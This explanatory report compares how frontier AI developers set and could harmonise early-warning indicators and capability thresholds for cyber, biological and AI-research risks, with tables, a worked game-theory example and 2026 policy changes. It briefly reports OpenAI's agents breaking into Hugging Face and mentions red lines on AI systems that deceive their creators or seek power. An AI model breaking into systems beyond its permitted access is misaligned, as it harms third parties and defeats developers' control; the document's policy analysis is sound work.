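# Shared early-warning indicators for dangerous capabilities across frontier AI developers

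## What is an early-warning indicator, and what would it mean to harmonise one?

The few companies that train the most capable AI models are called frontier developers. They test new models for dangerous capabilities, meaning things a model can do, or help a person do, that could lead to severe harm. Cyberattack, biological weapons and the automation of AI research get most of the attention. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for such capabilities and what it does when it finds them. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework in November 2025, a number that had more than doubled during that year.

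An early-warning indicator is a measurable sign that a model is approaching the point at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards. Some writers call it a "key risk indicator" or "tripwire". It might be a score on a set of hacking puzzles, or the share of a simulated attack that a model completes without help. As of mid-2026, each developer chooses its own indicators and the values that count as a warning. Harmonising them would mean making some of these choices jointly, so that a warning at one company means roughly what it means at another.

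### From scenario to response

Suppose a developer has just trained a model and must decide whether it could help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack. No single test is enough to decide this, so the developer works from an imagined attack to a measurement, and from the measurement to a decision. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version of 17 April 2026) covers all of these steps in the company's own terms.

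The chain starts with a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives advice on writing one in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). A good scenario specifies the attacker, the weakness the attacker exploits, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. For example, a moderately skilled criminal group might break into a mid-sized company and lock its files for ransom. The developer then looks for the bottlenecks, the stages at which such groups usually fail, because a model that helps only with the easy stages adds little to the threat.

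The developer derives a capability threshold from the scenario, which is the level of a dangerous capability at which its framework demands stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls this a critical capability level and defines it as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the foreseeable paths. Thresholds can also be based on things other than capability, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the alternatives. A developer can quite easily measure the computing power used in training, but more efficient methods may produce a dangerous model with less of it. A limit on risk itself, expressed as a probability and a size of harm, relates most directly to what people care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of a workshop held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, cites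 the comparison of aviation, where the US regulator accepts at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing. AI has no comparable record of accidents from which to estimate such a probability. Most developers have therefore settled on capability as a compromise, while a few start from an outcome they want to prevent and ask whether the model would make it achievable.

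Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", which no test measures directly, so the developer needs an indicator. One candidate is the average number of steps a model completes in a 32-step attack to take over a simulated corporate network. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the results. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, averaged 11 steps, and its Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16; neither finished the attack in any run. Two models from April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both averaged 22 steps and finished the attack in two and six runs out of ten, respectively. Anyone following the step count would have had a few months' notice of the first complete attack. The result is still a proxy, because such simulated networks generally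 lack the human defenders that a real intruder has to get past.

The trigger is the rule that turns an indicator's value into a required response. Google DeepMind's version is the "alert threshold", which it sets below the critical level so that a model's successors cannot reach that level unnoticed between full assessments. The company calls the gap between the two a safety buffer and says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress speeds up.

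The response is what the developer does after an alert. Google DeepMind first assesses more closely how near the model is to the critical level, with outside experts where needed, and then draws up a response plan. If the model has reached the critical level for cyber, the company recommends protecting its weights (the numerical parameters that make up the model) against insiders and well-resourced criminals. It also prepares a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable, before releasing the model externally. If the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may be little more than a new alert threshold.

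The Frontier Model Forum holds that no single evaluation is likely to establish whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. An indicator is therefore better understood as a signal that obliges the developer to investigate further. Harmonisation then requires less agreement than it may seem to, because companies can share an indicator and still judge for themselves whether a model has crossed the threshold.

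### Five things developers could have in common

Two developers who "agree about cyber risk" may track the same risks, word their thresholds alike, run the same tests, run them under the same conditions, or respond in the same way. In the cyber case, each kind of agreement guarantees little about the next.

Developers agree most easily on which risks to track. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum reported that every member's framework named advanced cyber threats as a key risk. But according to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic dropped the cyber category when it revised its policy that same month, although it still tests for cyber risks.

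Among companies that have a cyber threshold, the wording has partly converged. The Forum finds two recurring ideas, a model that helps people with little expertise mount sophisticated attacks and a model that carries out an entire attack alone. The first concerns uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's chance of success compared with a stated baseline without it. Frameworks describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words require. However, OpenAI defines its threshold by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its threshold by the harm that would follow, so the same model could meet the first and not yet the second, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

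Even with identical wording, companies would still need to agree on what to measure. The Forum listed nine public benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) that its members cite in connection with cyber risk. Seven each appear in only one company's documents, and the other two each appear in three companies' documents. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, tests ordinary software repair. The other, Cybench, consists of hacking puzzles. The best models now solve about 93 per cent of them, so the benchmark is saturated, meaning it no longer distinguishes between strong models. The Forum's list is not exhaustive, and companies also have private tests, but outsiders have little public evidence for comparing two developers.

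A shared test does not guarantee comparable results either. A model's score depends partly on its harness (the software, tools and instructions that surround it) and its token budget (the amount of text it may process in one run). On the 32-step network, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. Reported scores also vary widely on CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks drawn from real software vulnerabilities. On the full set, the best published success rate in the comparison by Anterola and colleagues is about 20 per cent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, in its own harness. Because the model, tasks and harness all differ, outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap reflects capability.

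Two developers could also respond differently to the same score obtained under the same conditions, because their frameworks let them take circumstances into account. Google DeepMind, for instance, considers what other public models can already do, so the safeguards a given score calls for depend partly on competitors' behaviour. If a rival's equally capable model is available with few safeguards, the company may judge that its own release adds little risk.

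Developers can also arrive at similar responses without a common indicator. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the protections on new models after internal tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon. The three companies had no common indicator, and they might not respond similarly again under more commercial pressure or to a less frightening risk.

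### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues define harmonisation as "a common minimum floor together with a shared measurement procedure". The floor is a trigger point by which every developer must react, though any developer may react sooner.

Under their lowest proposed floor for cyber, for example, a developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completes the whole 32-step attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. The test would use a budget of 100 million tokens, a fixed harness and a number of trials chosen beforehand. A company could act earlier, say when its models average 16 steps, but it could not wait until a model succeeds half the time. Each company could keep the terminology of its own framework.

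The definition needs both the minimum trigger and the measurement procedure. If developers adopted only the trigger, a company could stay below it, perhaps unintentionally, by testing with a small token budget or a poorly built harness. If they adopted only the procedure, their scores would be comparable, but each developer could still decide that its own score required no action.

Developers can exchange test results without harmonising their indicators, though people sometimes confuse the two. Through an exchange, each developer learns what the others have found and may well be alerted to a warning sign it would have missed. But an exchange does not commit anyone to a response, and recipients may misread the numbers unless the testing conditions match.

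At the opposite extreme, identical policies would require every company to adopt the same thresholds and safeguards. This would prevent a more careful company from setting stricter rules, and it would ignore release conditions, meaning who can use a model and how. Anterola and colleagues argue that a model might be unacceptable as a free download or a public service but potentially acceptable under tightly controlled access. A common floor can allow for this because it fixes when a warning is triggered but leaves most of the response open.

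The drawback is that the floor does least to align how developers respond to a warning. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber floor as a minimum tripwire for setting and auditing thresholds, and explicitly say that it is not a release rule. "Enhanced safeguards" could mean much more at one company than at another. The floor would let outsiders establish that both companies had received the same warning, which they cannot do now, but further rules would be needed to make the companies' responses comparable.

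Participants in the workshop behind *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned against groupthink and against applying one standard to every domain, because the evidence differs so much between them. Cybercrime is an established problem, for example, while the risks of autonomous AI are newer. The concern about domains is easy to accommodate, since a floor in one does not require a floor in another. Anterola and colleagues themselves decline to set a number for biological risk because the evidence is too thin. Groupthink is harder to address, because developers who all rely on one test share its blind spots. They would have to keep running their own tests above the floor, which a floor allows but does not ensure.

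### From company policies to calls for common thresholds

Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. Google DeepMind (2024) followed on 17 May 2024 with a framework in which early warning was central. The company promised to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reached a critical level.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the practice of a few firms became a voluntary pledge by sixteen companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that further organisations had joined by February 2025. The pledge's text, in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to set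 thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to check whether a model has breached them, "including monitoring how close a model or system is to such a breach". That clause comes close to requiring early-warning indicators, though the text does not use the term. The companies also agreed to explain how they chose their thresholds, to take input from trusted actors such as their home governments and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

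The Seoul text lets each company define its own thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether a threshold has been breached. It does not specify who should be able to make that assessment or require a common test, so two companies could keep all their commitments and still be impossible to compare.

Governments at the same summit set a more ambitious goal. According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds, including agreement on when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks without mitigation. More than a year later, in August 2025, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* still found it unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

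The explicit call for common early-warning thresholds came from scientists at a three-day meeting in Venice in September 2024. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series between researchers from China and Western countries. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the governance scholars Xue Lan and Gillian Hadfield among the participants. They met to find ways to enforce the "red lines" set at an earlier meeting in Beijing. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which reprints the Venice statement, lists the red lines as systems that autonomously replicate, improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, and systems that enable weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.

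IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) defines early-warning thresholds as levels of capability indicating that a model "may cross or come close to crossing a red line". The signatories presented them as a way to build on and harmonise the "existing patchwork of voluntary commitments" in company frameworks. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing, while the developer of a model above them would have to give the authorities a high-confidence safety case. States could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or deployment. Under the proposal, national rules might vary, but states should work towards recognising one another's frameworks and making them commensurable.

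The Venice proposal is stronger than a common floor on the response, most of which Anterola and colleagues leave to the developer. It is weaker on measurement because it specifies no indicator, test or testing conditions. Its signatories acknowledged that scientists would first have to agree more on the risks and the red lines themselves.

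## How far do the developers' warning signs agree today?

The twelve companies that had published a safety framework by December 2025 agreed fairly well on what a framework should contain, but much less on where the danger begins. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the broadest comparison, checks each framework for nine elements. It was published by METR, a research non-profit that introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. All twelve companies describe how they would limit misuse of a dangerous model, how they hold themselves accountable and how they will update their policy. Fewer include the four elements that bear more directly on warning signs.

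| Element | Companies that include it | Companies that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | 7 of 12 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Full capability elicitation means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate what it can do. Every company that says it intends to do this also has capability thresholds, but Elon Musk's xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, have thresholds without stating that intention. This is a serious omission because a weak test can make a model appear to fall below any threshold. Only six companies include all four elements: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Emirati firm G42.

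Three-quarters of the companies use thresholds, so a common minimum could build on existing ones, but these counts don't measure how high each threshold is. G42 requires stronger safeguards once a model could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon, while Microsoft sorts models into four levels of such help, yet both count simply as having thresholds. A firm promise to stop and a loosely worded one likewise both count as a condition for halting.

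Coverage also varies by risk. In METR's list of the dangers each framework covers, eleven of the twelve companies include biological or chemical weapons in some form. Ten include cyberattacks, or eleven counting the Canadian developer Cohere, which names malware. Only six name automated AI research, and Meta is not one of them. A shared indicator for AI research would therefore cover a risk that half of these companies do not yet name.

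### Which versions are in force

METR's comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. Both companies had replaced those versions by the end of April 2026.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and METR's *Published company policies* still listed it as the newest version on 19 November 2026. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. Because of competition, it does not commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations would show that a model has passed a threshold, so two companies could adopt its wording in full and still have no indicator in common.

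The rewrite also changed what Anthropic's entry under "conditions for halting" would mean. For models that pass its threshold for automated AI research, the company promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic cannot yet match them. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing.

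In late July, the latest version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* was still version 3.1, from April 2026. Its main addition is a set of "tracked capability levels", which sit below the critical levels and mark significant rather than severe risk. The company has set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none for cyberattack.

OpenAI's position is less settled. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was last updated on 15 April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a forthcoming model, Astra, had since come close to the framework's highest cyber level.

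OpenAI kept using the existing levels. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cyber, the first of the company's models to reach that level. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave a second model the same rating on 5 November. OpenAI's practice has moved on from the 2025 text, however. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new processes such as safety cases and a demand for stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended throughout training. A separate document on legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

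### How three developers draw their lines

The table below paraphrases the thresholds of Anthropic (version 3.4), OpenAI (version 2) and Google DeepMind (version 3.1). "Capability" thresholds concern what a model can do or help someone do, and "expected harm" thresholds concern the damage likely to follow.

| Risk | Developer | Who gets help, and with what | Compared with | Line drawn at | Levels |
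|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic | Lower: people with a basic technical background, with known weapons. Upper: a well-funded team without a world-leading specialist, with new weapons | Lower: not stated. Upper: a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Capability | Two |
| | OpenAI | High: novices with basic relevant training, with known threats. Critical: experts, with a highly dangerous new threat, or a model that completes the whole process without people | High: tools available in 2021. Critical: not stated | Capability | Two |
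| | Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources, in set scenarios (also covers radiological and nuclear weapons) | A world without generative AI | Expected harm | One critical, one lower tracked level |
| Cyberattack | Anthropic | No formal threshold | None | None | None |
| | OpenAI | High: attackers who want to work at scale. Critical: a model that attacks well-protected targets without human guidance | Not stated | Capability | Two |
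| | Google DeepMind | Attackers, with high-impact attacks | A world without generative AI | Expected harm | One |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic | The company itself: a model could replace all its research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly through automation | Staff costs, within a factor of five; the pace of progress without much help from AI | Capability or observed progress | One |
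| | OpenAI | The company itself. High: each researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automated AI research | The company's researchers and pace of progress in 2024 | Capability or observed progress | Two |
| | Google DeepMind | The company itself. Acceleration: use of the model has sped up AI progress substantially. Automation: a model could replace any Google team that works on improving AI | The historical pace of progress; human teams at similar cost | Capability or observed progress | Two |

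Anthropic's cyber row is empty because version 3.4 of its policy still has no threshold for cyberattack. It does have thresholds for known and for novel chemical or biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and for automated research. (Where a law defines catastrophic risk in its own terms, Anthropic deals with the requirement in separate compliance documents.) Version 2.2 did name cyber operations, so METR listed cyber among the risks that Anthropic covers. But in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, the company said that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present". Anthropic had not settled them when it removed the category in February 2026, so although it still runs cyber tests, no result obliges it under this policy to strengthen its safeguards.

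The baseline in the "compared with" column can change how much uplift an assessor finds. Suppose 2 in 100 teams could make a certain weapon with a search engine, 10 in 100 with a chatbot from 2023, and 14 in 100 with a new model (these numbers are invented). The new model adds 12 successes compared with a world without generative AI, but 4 compared with the models of 2023. Two assessors using these different baselines would both be right, but they could easily disagree on whether the uplift is "significant". Google DeepMind's baseline and OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools should give similar answers in most cases. Anthropic's 2023 baseline, which applies only to its upper weapons level, would give a smaller figure for the same model.

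Baselines fixed in the past have the important advantage of showing cumulative progress. If a company compared each new model only with the one before it, a series of small steps could carry its models a long way without any single step looking alarming. However, comparison with a fixed baseline becomes harder to run each year, because testers have to recreate conditions in which people no longer work.

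Whether a threshold is defined by capability or by expected harm affects when a warning is triggered. If companies everywhere started using AI to repair software flaws within hours of discovering them, a model that can break into a typical network today would cause less damage. OpenAI's cyber threshold would stay roughly where it is, apart from what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target. Google DeepMind's would move up, because the same capability would no longer lead to harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind's approach follows the actual danger more closely, but an outside auditor would have to estimate the number of attackers and the quality of defences as well as test the model.

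For automated AI research, all three companies look partly at how fast AI is progressing, and the developer itself benefits from the capability. The threshold therefore depends on the company. A model that could replace every researcher at a small developer might not be able to replace the strongest teams at Google, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's.

### Developers that draw other kinds of line

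Beyond these three companies, developers also differ on what a threshold is. The descriptions below come from the documents METR compared in December 2025.

Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to threat scenarios. It lists three chemical and biological outcomes, ranging from the spread of known medium-impact weapons among people of low and moderate skill to the development of novel high-impact agents by highly skilled groups. For each outcome, it describes what a group would have to do, such as consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk. The word "uniquely" implies a comparison with the help attackers could get elsewhere, including from competitors' models, so the threshold would arguably become harder to reach as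 those models improved. OpenAI avoids this by using the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

Microsoft grades each capability as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, "medium" means that a model gives some help to someone with a doctorate who wants to develop a known threat. This level is below the critical thresholds in the table above, so it serves as something like an early warning. Microsoft describes the levels in words rather than numbers to stay flexible while the science is young.

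Microsoft's labels also show why outsiders should not compare developers by the names of their levels. A model that meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education with a known weapon is "high" at Microsoft, and probably at OpenAI too. If the model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person, Microsoft calls it "critical". OpenAI would probably still call it "High", because it reserves "Critical" for new threats and for models that need no human help.

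xAI and Magic take the opposite approach from Microsoft and rely heavily on numerical benchmark results. An auditor might like this best, since two people can check a number and agree on it. But these are also the two companies that set thresholds without stating that they will bring out a model's full capability. Their wording is cautious too. xAI outlines thresholds and metrics that it "may utilize", while Magic calls its capability levels illustrative and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

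None of the twelve companies is Chinese. METR counts twenty companies that agreed, at the Seoul summit or afterwards, to publish a framework, so at least eight had not done so by December 2025. One of them is Zhipu.ai, which signed in Seoul. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which also train leading Chinese models, are not on METR's list. These companies may well test for dangerous capabilities without publishing a policy, but outsiders have no published thresholds to compare with those of other developers, and a common minimum standard would have to set them from scratch.

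### Where the lines meet

Developers agree most closely at the lower biological level. Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Magic and Microsoft all describe a person without expert training who could make a dangerous weapon with a model's help. They differ slightly on how much that person already knows. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, whereas G42 assumes only introductory biology. A common minimum standard could use this description without requiring any of them to rewrite much.

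Google DeepMind's description is harder to compare with the others because it defines the attacker by resources instead of knowledge. A skilled chemist working alone on a small budget would match its description but would not be a novice in OpenAI's sense. The developers also differ on the scale of damage. Anthropic's lower level requires "serious potential for catastrophic damages", and Google DeepMind's critical level requires severe harm. OpenAI's definition of "High" mentions known biological or chemical threats but specifies no minimum size. Under a literal reading, a model that helps novices carry out a small chemical attack could reach OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's new tracked level, yet stay below both Google DeepMind's critical level and Anthropic's lower one.

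Agreement is partial at the lower cyber level. Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level describe roughly the same harm, in which a model makes large-scale attacks on defended targets meaningfully easier. They consider a shared threshold there tractable. Their judgement is based on version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, but version 3.1 keeps the same wording for cyber. Anthropic, the third company, has no cyber threshold and would have to adopt one before it could align it with the others.

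Agreement generally weakens as the levels rise, but automated AI research is a partial exception. All three companies set a threshold at or near the point where a model can do the work of their human researchers, although they specify the cost and the number of people differently. Anterola and colleagues argue that a minimum threshold based on the pace of AI progress would already cover all three companies' wording.

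The upper biological levels have less in common. Anthropic and OpenAI both refer to new weapons, but OpenAI asks whether a model can help an expert, while Anthropic asks whether it can replace one. Anthropic's level concerns well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates, and weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Anthropic has changed its definition since version 2.2, in which the upper level concerned help for the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Google DeepMind has no separate level for novel weapons.

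OpenAI's Critical level for cyber has no counterpart at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and Anterola and colleagues conclude that developers cannot currently harmonise at that level. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical because, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's framework, this rating requires safeguards even while a model is still in development. Google DeepMind's framework has only one cyber level, which a considerably weaker model might already have reached, and Anthropic's policy has none.

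## Why would rival developers adopt the same warning signs, and what pulls them apart?

A developer that strengthens its safeguards protects the public only against its own model. If a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind acknowledge this in their policies. Anthropic calls it a collective action problem and warns that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Google DeepMind, in a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, expects society to be effectively protected "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". OpenAI accepts that its safeguards could reduce the risk less if a rival releases a poorly protected model.

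Each developer has an interest in how its rivals respond to danger. A company that reacts early may delay a product or make it less convenient, and its customers can go elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues argue that when one company adopts a weaker trigger, or one that outsiders cannot check, others come under pressure to match it. If a common warning sign made every developer react at the same known point, a careful company would lose fewer customers, although the first company to reach that point would still be the first to risk losing them.

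Shared tests could also cost less. Some of the most informative tests are slow and expensive, such as trials that measure whether a model's help improves people's laboratory work. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy announcement that it supported an extensive trial of this kind, and that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Developers would still have to test each model separately, but they could share the task design and perhaps the comparison group that works without AI.

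Finally, a developer gains little credit for being careful if outsiders can't see its tests. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the UK government's recommendation that thresholds rest on specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Customers, insurers and regulators could then reward stricter developers.

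### A worked example

Developers might still decline a common standard that would benefit them all. Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that may be approaching a dangerous capability. A strict developer reacts to the early warning, while a lenient one carries on. The invented payoffs below combine profit with the value each company places on a safe industry, with A's payoff listed first.

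| | B is strict | B is lenient |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 8, 8 | 3, 11 |
| **A is lenient** | 11, 3 | 6, 6 |

Both developers do better if both are strict (8 each) than if both are lenient (6 each). But if B is strict, A gets 8 for being strict and 11 for being lenient. If B is lenient, A gets 3 for being strict and 6 for being lenient. A therefore gains 3 points by being lenient whatever B does, and the same is true for B. If both follow this reasoning, they end up with 6 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

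Suppose a lenient developer risks a penalty P, such as a fine, a lost contract or damage to its reputation. If outsiders detect leniency with probability q, the expected penalty is q × P, and strictness is the better choice when this exceeds the 3 points gained from leniency. With P = 5, the probability of detection must exceed 60 per cent. At 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 1, so leniency still gains 2 points. At 70 per cent, the expected penalty is 3.5, so strictness is better by half a point.

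A shared indicator works by raising q, the chance of detection. If both developers run the same test under the same conditions and with the same trigger, an auditor can see when a model has crossed the trigger and its developer has done nothing. But if the penalty P is 3 or less, strictness is never the better choice, even when detection is certain.

An error-prone shared test could also discourage the strictness it is meant to support. Suppose the test leads outsiders to penalise a strict developer by mistake one time in ten. With P = 5, a strict developer then expects to lose 0.5, and the probability of detecting real leniency must exceed 70 per cent instead of 60.

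The example also leaves out that developers face this choice repeatedly. Suppose each stays strict as long as it sees the other being strict. A developer that becomes lenient first gains 3 points in that round, then loses 2 in every later round in which both are lenient, so two rounds of retaliation outweigh the gain. If the rival takes three rounds to notice, the gain is 9 points and retaliation must last five rounds to outweigh it. Developers could in principle sustain strictness this way without an outside enforcer, if they can observe each other quickly. Anthropic has adopted some similarly conditional commitments, which apply where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

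The example includes only two developers, but in reality there are more, and one that stays outside an agreement can undermine it for the rest. The payoffs do not include harm to the public, so an outcome that suits both companies might still be too dangerous. The example also assumes that somebody is willing and able to impose the penalty.

The gain from leniency may not always be as large as 3, either. Anthropic reports that it introduced its "ASL-3" safeguards, which mainly address chemical and biological misuse by people with modest resources, on its own and at reasonable cost. Developers have little need for an agreement on safeguards they can afford alone. Costs rise steeply at higher levels of capability. Anthropic cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably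 need help from the national security community. The case for acting together is strongest at these higher levels, where developers' thresholds also tend to have less in common.

### What a warning costs the developer

Safety precautions can interrupt a developer's work, as they did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release.

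A warning about OpenAI's next model, Astra, added to the delays. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyber. OpenAI slowed the model's development, as its framework required. On 18 August, many tasks involving Astra were still on hold. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, and it restarted ten days later. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from its new security standards and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models.

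Precautions also burden customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security, and initially limited the model's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

Not all of these costs stem from the warning about Astra, since the break-in would have required repairs anyway. But they show what a company can lose when it concludes that a model has crossed a threshold. The prospect of such losses can influence the judgement of even staff acting in good faith. They may ask for one more test before accepting a result that would hurt the company, but not before accepting a convenient one. Developers would probably accept a shared indicator more readily if it first led to closer assessment and only later to a halt.

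### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' policies also take competitors' behaviour into account. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and acknowledge the change publicly. To avoid a race to the bottom, the framework explicitly requires OpenAI to keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

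The clause's conditions are stricter than critics might expect. If two developers both had this clause, they could not use it to take turns undercutting each other, because only the more protective of the two could invoke it. However, a third developer with very weak safeguards could release both from part of their commitments. The clause is also hard to apply without common measurements. OpenAI would have to establish that a rival's model had reached a level OpenAI itself defined, and then compare the two companies' safeguards. A shared indicator would make the first step easier to check and harder to abuse.

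OpenAI justified Astra's release by the strength of its own safeguards and did not cite rivals' actions. But its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require a public acknowledgement at this step, as it does under the clause.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It had described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. By Anthropic's account, that promise held whether or not other developers did the same. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay only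 in the limited circumstances described earlier.

Competition was only part of Anthropic's reason for the change. It had hoped that its thresholds would help create a consensus. When a model reached one, the company would act, then use its evidence to persuade governments and other developers to follow. In practice, models came close to thresholds without clearly crossing them. Anthropic introduced the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty weakened its case to others. It also cited slow government action, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher levels that it might not be able to meet alone.

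Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. In remarks to Time magazine, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, he questioned whether unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive" and argued that Anthropic could have stated the condition from the start. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed that the company was basically giving up hard commitments but thought it more honest to say so than to break them quietly later.

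Anthropic's experience suggests that a developer cannot easily persuade others to adopt its warning sign after the sign has appeared. Rivals and governments had not agreed beforehand what the result would mean, and Anthropic was asking them to accept a conclusion that would be burdensome to act on, even though it was a competitor and its evidence was ambiguous.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

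Vague wording can lead to opposite conclusions even within a single company's policy. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cyber. For that level, OpenAI's framework lists the risks in one column of a table and the safeguards in the next. The safeguards include protections against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when the company uses the model internally on a large scale.

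Safety experts told Fortune at the time that OpenAI had failed to put these protections in place (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI replied that its framework requires them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy.

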